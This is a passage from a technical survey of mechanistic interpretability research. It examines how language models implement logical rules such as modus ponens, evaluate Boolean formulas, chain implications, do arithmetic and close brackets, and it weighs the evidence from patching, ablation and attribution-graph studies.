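*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studies problems with two rules and three facts. The rules might be "K or M implies R" and "S implies T", and the facts might be that K is true, M is false and S is true. The model has to find the truth value of one of the conclusions, R or T. After four or six solved examples, it writes a short proof, such as "S is true. S implies T; T True", which applies modus ponens. On the version with "or", Gemma-2-9B got about 83% of proofs right and Mistral-7B about 70%.

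The team analysed only the first letter of the proof, which is K for a question about R and S for a question about T. To choose it, the model has to find the relevant rule and a relevant fact before it has written anything down. The base and donor prompts differed only in the letter they asked about. The team patched each attention head's output from the donor run into the base run and measured how far the logits moved from K towards S. In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads stood out, and they fell into four families:

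1. Four *rule-locating heads* attend from the letter in the question to the same letter in the rules. One of them puts more than 85% of its attention there.
2. Three *mover heads* carry this information to the last token of the prompt.
3. Four *fact-processing heads* attend from the last token to the facts that the rule needs.
4. Two *decision heads* attend to the letter that the model then outputs.

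To test whether these heads are enough, the team froze all the other heads at their donor values from the question's letter onwards. The model kept 94% of its usual preference for the correct letter over the donor's. With every head frozen, it preferred the donor's letter as strongly as it normally prefers the correct one. Freezing any one family along with the other heads lowered the 94% to 17% or less. The MLPs were never frozen, so the test doesn't show that the 13 heads are enough without them.

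Hong and colleagues also tested the heads' individual roles. If rule-locating heads find a rule by its content, reversing the order of the rules should change which positions they attend to, although the right answer stays the same. The team replaced only the rules' key vectors with those from a prompt that listed the rules in reverse order. The largest effects came from keys that the rule-locating heads use. In Gemma-2-9B each key serves two heads, so this result can't distinguish the effect of one head in a pair from that of the other. When the team swapped the truth values of the facts instead, the fact-processing heads had the largest effects.

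These experiments support the claim that, on prompts in this format, Gemma-2-9B uses different heads to find the relevant rule and to choose a fact to cite. They provide less evidence about modus ponens. For a question about T, the correct proof begins with S whether S is true or false, so the model can output S by finding "T" in the rules and copying the letter before "implies". It needs the truth value of S only when it writes "T True" or "T undetermined". The "or" rule is a better test, because the model must cite K rather than M when only K is true.

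In the "or" experiments, S was also true in every problem the model had to solve. Hong and colleagues did this to prevent a shortcut that would let the model skip finding the rule, but as a result they tested no prompt in which the single-condition rule's condition was false.

Different models can also solve the same task through different internal processes. Gemma-2-27B has extra heads that respond to "and" and "or", and some of its fact-processing heads affect the output without going through the decision heads. A three-layer transformer trained only on these problems reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its steps were much less clearly separated, and it had already computed part of the answer by its second layer.

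### Stages in evaluating a formula

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) covered more kinds of logic and looked for stages of processing instead of a small circuit. In a typical prompt, K is true, M is false, R is defined as "not K or not M", and the model must give the value of R. The problems come from 11 laws of Boolean algebra, such as De Morgan's laws and double negation, and some require an intermediate result. The team tested two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

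None of the 11 laws is modus ponens, and the prompts don't require the model to use the laws. It can solve the example by working out "not K", "not M" and then "or", without using De Morgan's laws. The prompts can therefore support, at most, claims about how the model evaluates short formulas. With the facts first, Qwen3-14B got 100% of the De Morgan problems right but only 54% of those based on contradictions such as "K and not K", which is false whatever K is. A model that reliably applied general rules for "and" and "not" would get both kinds right.

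Chen and colleagues ablated one part of the prompt in one layer at a time, replacing its attention and MLP outputs with their average over the whole prompt. Ablating the facts did the most damage in early layers, ablating the formula in middle layers, and ablating the question in late layers. This order stayed the same when the formula came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

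The researchers then changed one truth value so that the correct answer flipped, and restored the original activations one token at a time. This best recovered the original answer at the changed word in early layers, at the end of the formula in middle layers, and at the end of the question in late layers. Much of this pattern would appear in any transformer that solves the task, because the two prompts differ in a single word and information about that word has to reach the final token before the model can answer. The result at the end of the formula is more informative, since the model could have sent the information straight from the facts to the question.

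Ablating heads gave clear results only in the Qwen models. In Qwen3-14B, ablating eight heads that retrieve facts lowered the correct answer's lead in probability by 0.24, while ablating eight heads from outside the identified roles raised it by 0.02. In Llama, ablating eight heads of any role reduced accuracy to about the same level, and Mistral was sensitive even to the ablation of unrelated heads. The analysis used only pairs in which a model answered both prompts correctly. Llama and Mistral did so for 35% to 40% of pairs. Guessing independently on each prompt would get both right 25% of the time, so their samples probably contain many lucky guesses.

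The two accounts put the steps in different orders, and differences between the prompts explain much of this. Hong's team found that the model starts from the question and works back to a rule and then a fact, whereas Chen's team found that facts matter first and the question last. Hong's problems contain two rules, and the question determines which one is relevant, so the model can't select a rule before processing the question. Chen's simplest problems contain only one formula, which the model can evaluate as it processes the text. Both teams also found heads in later layers that attend back to the facts. In Chen's study, this late use of the facts was stronger on harder problems, with an average correlation of 0.45.

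### Syllogisms and prior knowledge

Ordinary words, unlike letters such as K and M, have meanings that can suggest an answer. Given "All dogs are mammals. All mammals are animals. Therefore, all dogs are", a model can output "animals" by combining the two premises or by using what it learned about dogs in training. Kim, Valentino and Freitas looked for circuits for syllogisms like this in GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen and Llama models. Maltoni and Ferrara, in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, summarise the result as a high-level circuit that different models share, with contamination from pretraining knowledge. Chen and colleagues say the circuit's parts retrieve the premises and assemble the conclusion.

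Contamination by prior knowledge weakens the claim that a circuit applies a formal rule. A rule for "All A are B; all B are C; therefore all A are C" should give the same result whether the conclusion is familiar, false or meaningless. A circuit that works only when the conclusion is believable may be retrieving a fact. Premises whose valid conclusion is false, such as "All dogs are reptiles. All reptiles are birds", help distinguish the two because prior knowledge and the rule favour different answers.

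A circuit for this form may not work for other valid forms. For example, to infer "No B are C; all A are B; therefore no A are C", the model must carry over a negation as well as link two terms. To extend the claim to this form, a researcher would have to test the original circuit on it, unchanged, with the rest of the model disabled.

### Four donors for a conditional instruction

Following a conditional instruction involves two separate tasks, testing whether the condition holds and retrieving the right consequence. A general mechanism for modus ponens would also have to do both. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) told models to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, and included eight worked examples in each prompt. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B in six languages, keeping the numerals and answer words the same across languages.

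When the donor prompt uses the normal instruction, the truth of the condition and the answer word change together, so it is hard to tell which of them a layer carries. To separate them, Thavarasa and Sukumar also used a reversed instruction, under which numbers greater than 5 give "cat" and the rest give "dog". In the table, the base prompt has the normal instruction and the number 7. The last two columns give the answer the base run should produce after the researchers copy in the donor's vector for the last token at one layer.

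| Prompt | Instruction and number | Its own answer | Answer if the vector carries the truth of the condition | Answer if it carries the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Normal, 7 | dog | dog | dog |
| Outcome donor | Normal, 3 | cat | cat | cat |
| Mapping donor | Reversed, 7 | cat | dog | cat |
| Null donor | Reversed, 3 | dog | cat | dog |

The mapping donor and the null donor distinguish the two possibilities. In Gemma-3-4B with English prompts, vectors from layers 20 to 22 behaved as if they carried the condition. At those layers, the mapping donor never changed the answer, and the null donor changed it at least 97% of the time. At layer 23, the mapping donor changed the answer 99% of the time and the null donor never did, because the model had by then turned the truth value into a word.

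Before running the full set of experiments, the researchers decided to call the condition isolated if, at the layer where the outcome donor was most effective, the null donor changed at least 60% of answers and the mapping donor changed at most 20%. Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 met this standard. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where the null donor changed 57% of answers, though this combination met the standard at an earlier layer. The same kind of band appeared for other answer words, for a rule with three possible answers, and for conditions such as "the letter is a vowel".

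They then looked for the step that picks the answer word. For each model, they used a version of distributed alignment search to find a subspace whose values switch the answer between "dog" and "cat". Its IIA was 1.00 on 32 held-out inputs. When they applied the same subspace to a rule with the answers "fox" and "owl", it switched at most 1.3% of answers in any model.

Training on one pair of words might have favoured a direction that works only for those words, so the researchers also trained a subspace in Gemma-3-4B on "dog"/"cat" and "block"/"allow" together. It scored 1.00 on both pairs but switched less than 1% of answers for "fox"/"owl". In the same model, the subspace for "dog" and "cat" worked almost perfectly when the instructions were in Tamil or Chinese and the answer words were unchanged. These subspaces therefore seem to control particular words rather than the general operation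 of choosing the answer the rule assigns.

Without the "fox"/"owl" test, the IIA of 1.00 would have looked like evidence for a general component that fetches the answer. Testing more "dog"/"cat" inputs wouldn't have revealed the mistake, since a larger run with 100 test inputs still gave an IIA of 0.98 to 0.99, while transfer to the new words stayed close to zero. This problem is more ordinary than the subspace illusions described earlier, because the direction may really help to produce "dog" or "cat" but have no role in producing other answers.

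The failure doesn't prove that the models lack a general mechanism for choosing the answer. The search covered linear subspaces at the layer where the answer word first appears, a likely place to find directions for particular words. A general mechanism might operate in an earlier layer or in a form that a linear search would miss. Thavarasa and Sukumar limit their conclusion to the methods they tried.

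A different test gives stronger evidence that the condition is general. A truth value computed under the reversed instruction also works under the normal one, so it doesn't depend on which word each outcome leads to. However, the researchers found the band separately for each condition and pair of answer words, and did not test whether a truth direction learned for one condition works for another.

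They also note that a further swap would determine whether the band carries a truth value or the number itself. Suppose the donor's condition is that 4 is greater than 3, and the base's condition is that 2 is greater than 5. If the band carries "true", the base's output should change from "cat" to "dog". If it carries 4, the output should still be "cat", because 4 is not greater than 5.

### Deduction with several steps

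Maltoni and Ferrara trained small transformers to combine several rules. In their first task, the network receives five implications between letters and outputs whether another implication follows. For example, A → D follows from A → B, B → C and C → D. The network writes out the chain before giving its answer. After training on 3,072 examples, a version with two layers, one attention head per layer and no MLP got nearly 100% of 1,024 new ones right. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are about 469 billion possible problems.

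The network is small enough to follow the whole procedure:

1. In the first layer, the head copies each rule's first letter to the position of its second letter. In "A → B", the position of "B" then also holds "A".
2. When the network has written "A →", the second layer's head searches the rules for a position that holds "A", and copies "B" from it.
3. After writing "A → B", the network searches for a rule whose first letter is "B" and uses it to start the next step.
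4. At the end, it checks whether the letter it has to reach is among the second letters in the chain it has written.

The second step uses an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Maltoni and Ferrara inspected attention and decoded internal vectors without intervening on them, so they did not test the procedure causally. But in a network with no MLP and one head per layer, attention is the only way to move information between tokens. On 4,096 new problems, the second layer put more than 99% of its attention on the expected place in both the second and third steps. This makes a different explanation unlikely for problems of this kind.

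The procedure also depends on the prompt format. Every prompt contains five rules with their letters in fixed positions, and the network uses those positions to distinguish the first half of a rule from the second. The evidence therefore covers chains of up to five steps in this format, but not longer lists or rules written in ordinary sentences.

In an earlier version of the experiment, every valid problem had a full chain of five steps, and every invalid one contained an extra letter that broke the chain. A two-layer network trained to give only the verdict learned the task by counting distinct letters instead of checking the chain. After Maltoni and Ferrara varied the length of the valid chains, networks trained on the verdict alone memorised their training examples and did no better than chance on new ones, even when the networks were larger.

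In a second task, which Brinkmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, the network has to give the path from the root of a tree to a chosen leaf. It must find the whole path before it outputs the first node. A six-layer network reached 99.9% accuracy on this task. It works backwards from the leaf, one step per layer. When the path has more steps than the network has layers, there is good evidence that the network finds several shorter paths in parallel and merges them, but nobody has explained exactly how the merging works.

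Maltoni and Ferrara warn that small networks like theirs show what a transformer can do, but not what large language models actually do. They add that studies of pretrained models often can't rule out sophisticated statistical shortcuts. Hong's team's work supports the first warning, because the three-layer network they trained solved the same problems as Gemma in a different way.

In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied written-out reasoning in four pretrained models (Llama-3.1-8B, two Qwen3 models and Phi-4). The prompts show several solved problems in a symbolic format. Each line gives the facts used, the rule's number and the new fact that follows. The models were least certain when choosing a fact, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule, so the researchers looked for the attention heads responsible for these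 choices.

To study rule choice, the team took a problem and replaced the condition of a rule used in the solution with an unproved letter. The rule no longer applied, so the model should have chosen a different one. The team then restored each head's original value in the changed prompt and measured how much this raised the probability of the original rule. Restoring values at the rule's text identified heads that read the rule, and restoring them just before the choice identified heads that help make the choice. In Llama, restoring a single head's value raised the probability of the original rule by more than 30 percentage points on average.

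Nguyen and colleagues next set the outputs of the most important heads to zero. Removing about 3% of a model's heads, covering all three choices, reduced its accuracy on individual reasoning steps to nearly zero. Removing the same number of random heads reduced accuracy much less. Removing the important heads also lowered accuracy on ProntoQA and ProofWriter, two existing tests of deduction. Phi-4 fell to 44.6% on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and to 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three. The team attributes most of the remaining correct answers to guessing.

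These results show that the heads are necessary for this kind of reasoning trace, and that they matter beyond the problems used to find them. But the ProntoQA and ProofWriter prompts used the same symbolic format, so they test new content more than a new way of reasoning. The heads also matter for tasks other than logic. The results section reports that removing all three groups lowered performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, substantially more than removing random heads did, although the introduction describes the drop as slight.

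Even intact, Qwen3-8B got only about 65% of individual steps right on the team's own problems, and Llama only about 50%. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to reasoning in free-form text, and that MLPs, which they did not study, may also contribute.

### Separating modus ponens from template matching

In Maltoni and Ferrara's network, an induction head does the pattern matching that modus ponens requires. It finds a rule whose condition matches and copies the consequence. A network can therefore apply a rule by matching a pattern, so asking which pattern it matches, and on which inputs, is more useful than asking whether it matches patterns or applies rules.

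Besides copying, a plausible alternative to modus ponens is *two-way matching*, which finds a conditional containing the stated fact and outputs the other half of the conditional. Given "If A then B" and B, this rule outputs A, which is the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*. The table gives each rule's output on four prompts.

| Prompt | Modus ponens | Copying from the last conditional | Two-way matching |
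|---|---|---|---|
| If A then B. A. | B | B | B |
| If A then B. D. | Nothing | B | Nothing |
| If C then D. If A then B. C. | D | B | D |
| If A then B. B. | Nothing | B | A |

Irrelevant premises are enough to detect simple copying, and most of these studies include them. Hong's prompts contain a second rule, Nguyen's contain between 8 and 18 rules and facts, and Maltoni and Ferrara's can contain implications outside the chain. But two-way matching and modus ponens give the same output on the first three prompts and differ only on the last, an invalid lookalike of the first.

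The prompts used to find circuits in the pretrained models don't provide this test. Hong's facts concern only the conditions of rules, never their conclusions, so affirming the consequent can't arise. Chen's problems contain no conditionals. The instructions that Thavarasa and Sukumar used include an "otherwise", so every input has a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues left questions that the rules and facts couldn't settle out of the problems they built. Their experiment with replaced rule conditions comes closest, because it shows that the choice of rule depends on whether its condition matches a known fact. But the correct response to the change was still to choose another rule rather than to draw no conclusion.

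The small network provides better evidence about direction. It searches only the first halves of the rules when it continues a chain, so it shouldn't infer A from A → B and B. This prediction comes from its internal procedure, and somebody could test it on new prompts.

Testing with new symbols is a separate control, which checks whether the model relies on stored special cases. Most of these studies chose letters at random, so their results are unlikely to depend on a few particular letters. But the researchers usually tested a circuit on the same kind of symbol they had used to find it. A stricter test would find the circuit using letters and then apply it, without further fitting, to ordinary words, invented words and whole sentences. The failure with "fox" and "owl" shows why this test has to check the model's internal values as well as its answers.

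Correct answers to the invalid prompts wouldn't by themselves show that a model applies modus ponens, because it could use two-way matching and have a separate mechanism that blocks a few familiar fallacies. An interchange intervention could help detect this. A researcher who has found a component that seems to record whether a rule's condition holds could run the model on "If A then B. B." and insert the component's value into a run on "If A then B. A." If the component does record whether the condition holds, the model should stop answering "B", because the condition didn't hold in the first prompt. If it records only that the fact appears somewhere in the rule, the answer shouldn't change, because the value is the same in both prompts.

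## Arithmetic and brackets in language models that use several mechanisms at once

Researchers searching for modus ponens looked for components with one clear function, such as testing whether a rule's condition holds. Language models can also reach an answer by adding up the effects of many components that each slightly raise the logits of certain outputs. "The model applies the rule" can then mean either that the outputs follow the rule although no single component computes it, or that some component computes the rule's answer although other components may outweigh it. Research on arithmetic has mostly found the first, and research on closing brackets in computer code has found clear examples of the second.

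### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B solve problems such as "226 − 68 =", where the correct next token is "158". They concentrated on Llama3-8B, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, and looked for its arithmetic circuit using only prompts it answered correctly.

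Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. This figure is based on how close the correct answer's logit comes to the highest logit, not on how many problems the circuit alone gets right. Because the circuit includes most of the model's MLPs, finding it shows more about where the model does arithmetic than about how it does it.

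To find out how, the team examined individual MLP units, or neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep the faithfulness high. The team assigned these neurons to heuristics as follows:

1. They recorded how active a neuron was for every pair of numbers.
2. They calculated which answers the neuron's output makes more likely.
3. They combined the two to find the problems on which the neuron does most to raise the correct answer's logit.
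4. They compared these problems with the ones a proposed heuristic covers, such as "the answer is between 150 and 180".
5. If the overlap was above 60%, they assigned the neuron to that heuristic.

For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons fitted at least one heuristic. The team defined the types of heuristic after looking at the neurons' activity, and they acknowledge that other human-defined categories might have been possible.

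One neuron that matters for 226 − 68 is active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one operand, such as 226 being even. In a simplified example, one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to every number from 140 to 165, and a third adds 1 to every number ending in 8. The total for 158 is 3 and no other number gets more than 2, so the three neurons together produce the correct answer even though none of them computes 226 − 68 on its own.

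Ablations support this account. Disabling all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. The model still got most of the covered problems right, partly because several heuristics apply to each one. Disabling neurons drawn from all the heuristics that apply to a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number from heuristics that don't apply.

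The account is weaker at explaining why the model makes mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones actually had more applicable neurons on average. Those neurons raised the correct answer's logit only slightly less than the applicable neurons did in the problems the model got right.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. However, heuristics and algorithms are not sharply distinct. If one group of neurons always found the last digit of the answer, and another always found the right block of ten numbers, the two groups together would solve every problem in scope. A model made of heuristics can therefore apply a rule, in the sense that its outputs always follow it, provided that the heuristics cover every case and the correct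 answer always gets the highest total. By Davies's criterion, the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 is a common cause for one band of subtractions, but the team found no common cause for subtraction as a whole.

### Addition by trigonometry

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a more unified procedure. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively.

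They propose that the models represent a number *a* by its position on a line and on four circles, which can be written as nine values:

*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so a line combined with several circles is called a generalised helix. The numbers 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle with *T* = 10, because they have the same last digit, but at different points on the circle with *T* = 100.

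To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on one sum and replaced its vector for the first number with a helix approximation of a different number. They then measured how much this raised the logit of the answer to the sum with the different number. The helix approximation raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's real vector and 6.13 for an approximation that kept the directions in which the vectors vary most. On three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than that second approximation, so the models' representations of numbers probably contain more than the helix.

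In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for *a* + *b*, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this process as the Clock algorithm, which was proposed for modular addition in small networks. They found evidence that the MLPs read the helices for *a* and *b* and write one for the sum, but they could not isolate the calculation in between, which is also the step in dispute for the small networks.

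The two accounts are largely compatible, and both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons follow waves in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, with the same periods as the circles. A neuron that is active only near the peak of a wave with period 10 could respond to sums ending in 8, and a neuron that receives a wave with a longer period could respond to a range of sums. The helix may therefore describe the information the neurons use, while the heuristics describe how each neuron responds to it.

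They disagree about whether the neurons jointly carry out one algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark treat the helix for *a* + *b* as compelling evidence for the Clock, though they accept that the Clock could be one of several methods a model uses. But any model that answers correctly has to represent the sum somewhere before its output, whichever method it used. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, even though Llama was by far the most accurate.

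A researcher could look for a difference by turning only the circle for last digits by one step, before the model computes the sum. If one general procedure computes the last digit, the answer's last digit should go up by one whatever numbers are being added. If separate heuristics handle different ranges, it might go up by one in some ranges but not in others.

Both accounts cover only numbers that fit into a single token. Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into digits, so it needs further steps to combine the digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that studying such models might lead to different conclusions.

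### Rules for when a neuron matters

Nikankin's team chose the types of heuristic by hand. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, May 2026) introduces a method that searches for them automatically, and applies it to GPT-J and two Qwen2 models. A language model first compares problems the network gets right with problems it gets wrong, and suggests properties that might separate them, such as "first operand divisible by 3". An algorithm then combines the useful properties into if-then rules. Finally, the researchers ablate groups of neurons and repeatedly split any group that might contain an important one, until they find individual neurons whose ablation changes whether answers are correct. Here a "neuron" is one coordinate of an MLP's output, not one of the MLP's internal units.

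For each of these neurons, the method looks for a rule that predicts which problems the ablation will affect. Across arithmetic and a second task, it found 1,749 influential neurons. Only 399 of them, about 23%, had a rule that predicted the effects well on new examples (a correlation of at least 0.7, where 1 is perfect). For the other 77%, the researchers could show that a neuron matters but could not predict as accurately which problems it affects.

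Between them, the ablations turned at least 97.6% of correct arithmetic answers into wrong ones. They also corrected up to 72.8% of wrong answers, which suggests that some neurons push the network towards mistakes. A rule in this method describes when the network depends on a neuron, which is different from a rule the network applies to get its answer. For example, if ablating a neuron makes the network get sums wrong when the first number is divisible by 3, the network might not be testing for divisibility.

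### Tracing features on one prompt

Other researchers trace the connections between features rather than between neurons. Sparse autoencoders can find the features in a vector, but they don't show how the network computed that vector from earlier ones. A *transcoder* is a related network that takes the input of an MLP and approximates its output using only a few active features at a time, so it can replace the MLP. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* inserts sparse autoencoders and transcoders into GPT-2 small to trace the effect of one feature on another exactly.

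Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the approach further in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They used *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. Replacing all the MLPs with these transcoders gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The team had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, which removed the easiest predictions from the comparison.

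A replacement that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to the original, so the team corrects it for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and its *normalisation* factors, which rescale the vectors between steps.
2. They fix the attention patterns and factors at these values in the replacement model.
3. At each layer and token, they add an *error term*, the difference between the original MLP's output and the transcoder's approximation.
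4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. They remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output.

The result is an *attribution graph*. With attention and normalisation fixed, a feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features. For example, an earlier feature with an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1. The last step typically removes about 90% of the nodes, and the remaining graph still explains 80% of the behaviour.

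The corrected replacement model matches the original on that prompt by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. Error terms have no inputs in the graph, so the graph does not explain any influence that passes through them. The team therefore changes features in the original model and compares the effects with the graph's predictions. Some of these comparisons also succeed by construction, because the method holds the layers it intervenes on at chosen values. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important test.

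### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Both Anthropic papers analyse a sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model that the company released in October 2024. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the model works along several paths at once. The simplified graph contains these steps:

- On an approximate path, features for adding something near 57 activate features for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". These activate features for a sum near 92.
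- On a last-digit path, features for adding a number ending in 9 activate features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". These activate features for a sum ending in 5.
- Features that combine the two paths raise the logit of 95.

Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, and the closest to 92 is 95. If the model chose the nearest number with the right last digit, the approximate path would have to be accurate to within 5. When it was further off, the answer would be wrong by a multiple of 10. The account could therefore be tested by checking the model's mistakes, without looking inside it. This prediction is only rough, because the real graph also contains a path of intermediate precision.

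The features for pairs of last digits work like a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the network needs an intermediate step like this. A feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers and becomes active if the total is above a threshold. The sums 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 use the same numbers as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the combined contributions are the same for both groups. A feature that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This means that no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers without also responding to a sum of 4 or 6.

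The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the approximate path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than 92, which would have matched the last digit of 6 + 6. The experiments are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but they don't show exactly what the model does when one input to a path is missing.

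Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for the sum in that conversation showed the same kinds of feature as the graph for the shorter prompt, and did not show the procedure the model described. The team suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's description of the rule it applied is therefore weak evidence about its internal process, even when its answer is right.

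One feature from this graph is also active outside simple sums. The feature for last digits 6 and 9 was active in a table of costs, in astronomical measurements and in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's year of publication is its volume number plus 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for last digits 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence of a common cause in very different texts, although the texts share only one entry in an addition table, not addition as a whole.

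### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph describes one prompt because the active features, attention patterns and error terms all change with the input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected replacement model to a straight-line approximation of a curve at one point, which fits near that point but may be far off elsewhere. A graph for 36 + 59 therefore doesn't establish how the model adds 48 and 77. To look beyond single prompts, the team plotted each feature's activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots show exactly when each feature is active across those sums, but not how features influence each other on each sum.

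Fixing the attention patterns causes a more basic problem for rules such as modus ponens, because the graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to one token instead of another. In the small network that chains implications, attention finds the rule whose condition matches, so a graph of this kind would leave out the most important step. Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap in a graph for a French prompt about the opposite of "small", where a crucial interaction seemed to work by changing where heads attend.

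Their examples are also selected. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

*Global weights* are an attempt to describe connections that hold on every prompt. When one feature influences a later one directly through the residual stream, the strength of the connection depends only on the transcoder's weights. Ameisen and colleagues call it a *virtual weight*, *V*. The trouble is that millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs have large virtual weights even though they are never active together on ordinary text. The team calls this *interference*. One remedy is to study only the features that are active in a small domain, as they did for the addition of small numbers. Another is to adjust each weight by how strongly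 the features are active together:

adjusted weight = *V* × (average of *a*<sub>*i*</sub>*a*<sub>*j*</sub>) / (average of *a*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the activation of the earlier feature and *a*<sub>*j*</sub> that of the later one. If the two features are never active at the same time, the adjusted weight is 0.

The adjustment makes the connections much easier to interpret, but it weakens the main reason for using weights. The averages come from a sample of text, so the adjusted weights can omit a connection that matters only on an unusual input. The unadjusted weights include that connection, along with many that never matter. The adjusted weights also leave out influence that passes through attention and deal poorly with features that suppress each other. They are useful for generalising from one prompt to the kinds of text in the sample, but not for worst-case claims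 about new kinds of input.

### When faulty mechanisms outweigh sound ones

In the addition studies, the partial mechanisms mostly work together. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied a task on which such mechanisms often conflict. Code such as "print(str(str(123" needs three closing brackets, and the models they tested have to choose between separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets. Unlike the bracket networks trained to label whole strings, these language models learned about brackets from general text and code.

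The team tested seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. All seven were correct on every prompt that needed one or two brackets. Most did poorly on prompts that needed three or four, and the four GPT-2 models got every four-bracket prompt wrong.

To find out why, Rai and colleagues measured each attention head's direct effect on the output to see which of the four tokens it favoured. They counted a head as accurate for a number of brackets if it favoured the right token at least 70% of the time. A head that always favours the three-bracket token would be accurate for three brackets without responding to the prompt. They therefore described a head as part of a *sound mechanism* only if it was accurate for more than one number of brackets.

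| Model | Heads in total | Accurate for one number of brackets | For two | For three | For all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama2-7b | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

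One head in CodeLlama favoured the right token almost 100% of the time for each of the four numbers of brackets. The full model averaged 96%, so the other components made it less accurate than this one head. GPT-2 XL is a more extreme case because it got every prompt with three or four brackets wrong, even though one of its heads was accurate for three of the four numbers. That head must have favoured the right token on most prompts for at least one of the two numbers that the model always got wrong.

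This can happen because the components' contributions to the logits add up. Suppose a sound head adds 2 to the correct token's logit, and four less reliable components each add 0.6 to the logit of the same wrong token. The wrong token gets 2.4 in total, so the model predicts it. If a researcher multiplies the sound head's output by 1.5, the correct token gets 3, and the model predicts that instead.

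Rai and colleagues tried this on the real models. They ranked the heads by how many different bracket counts they handle and how reliably they promote the right token, then multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on prompts with three and four brackets from 0% to about 100%. Strengthening up to 60 heads had a similar effect in every model except GPT-2 Small, which still failed with four brackets. Accuracy with one and two brackets stayed nearly perfect, so the change did not simply push the models towards longer tokens.

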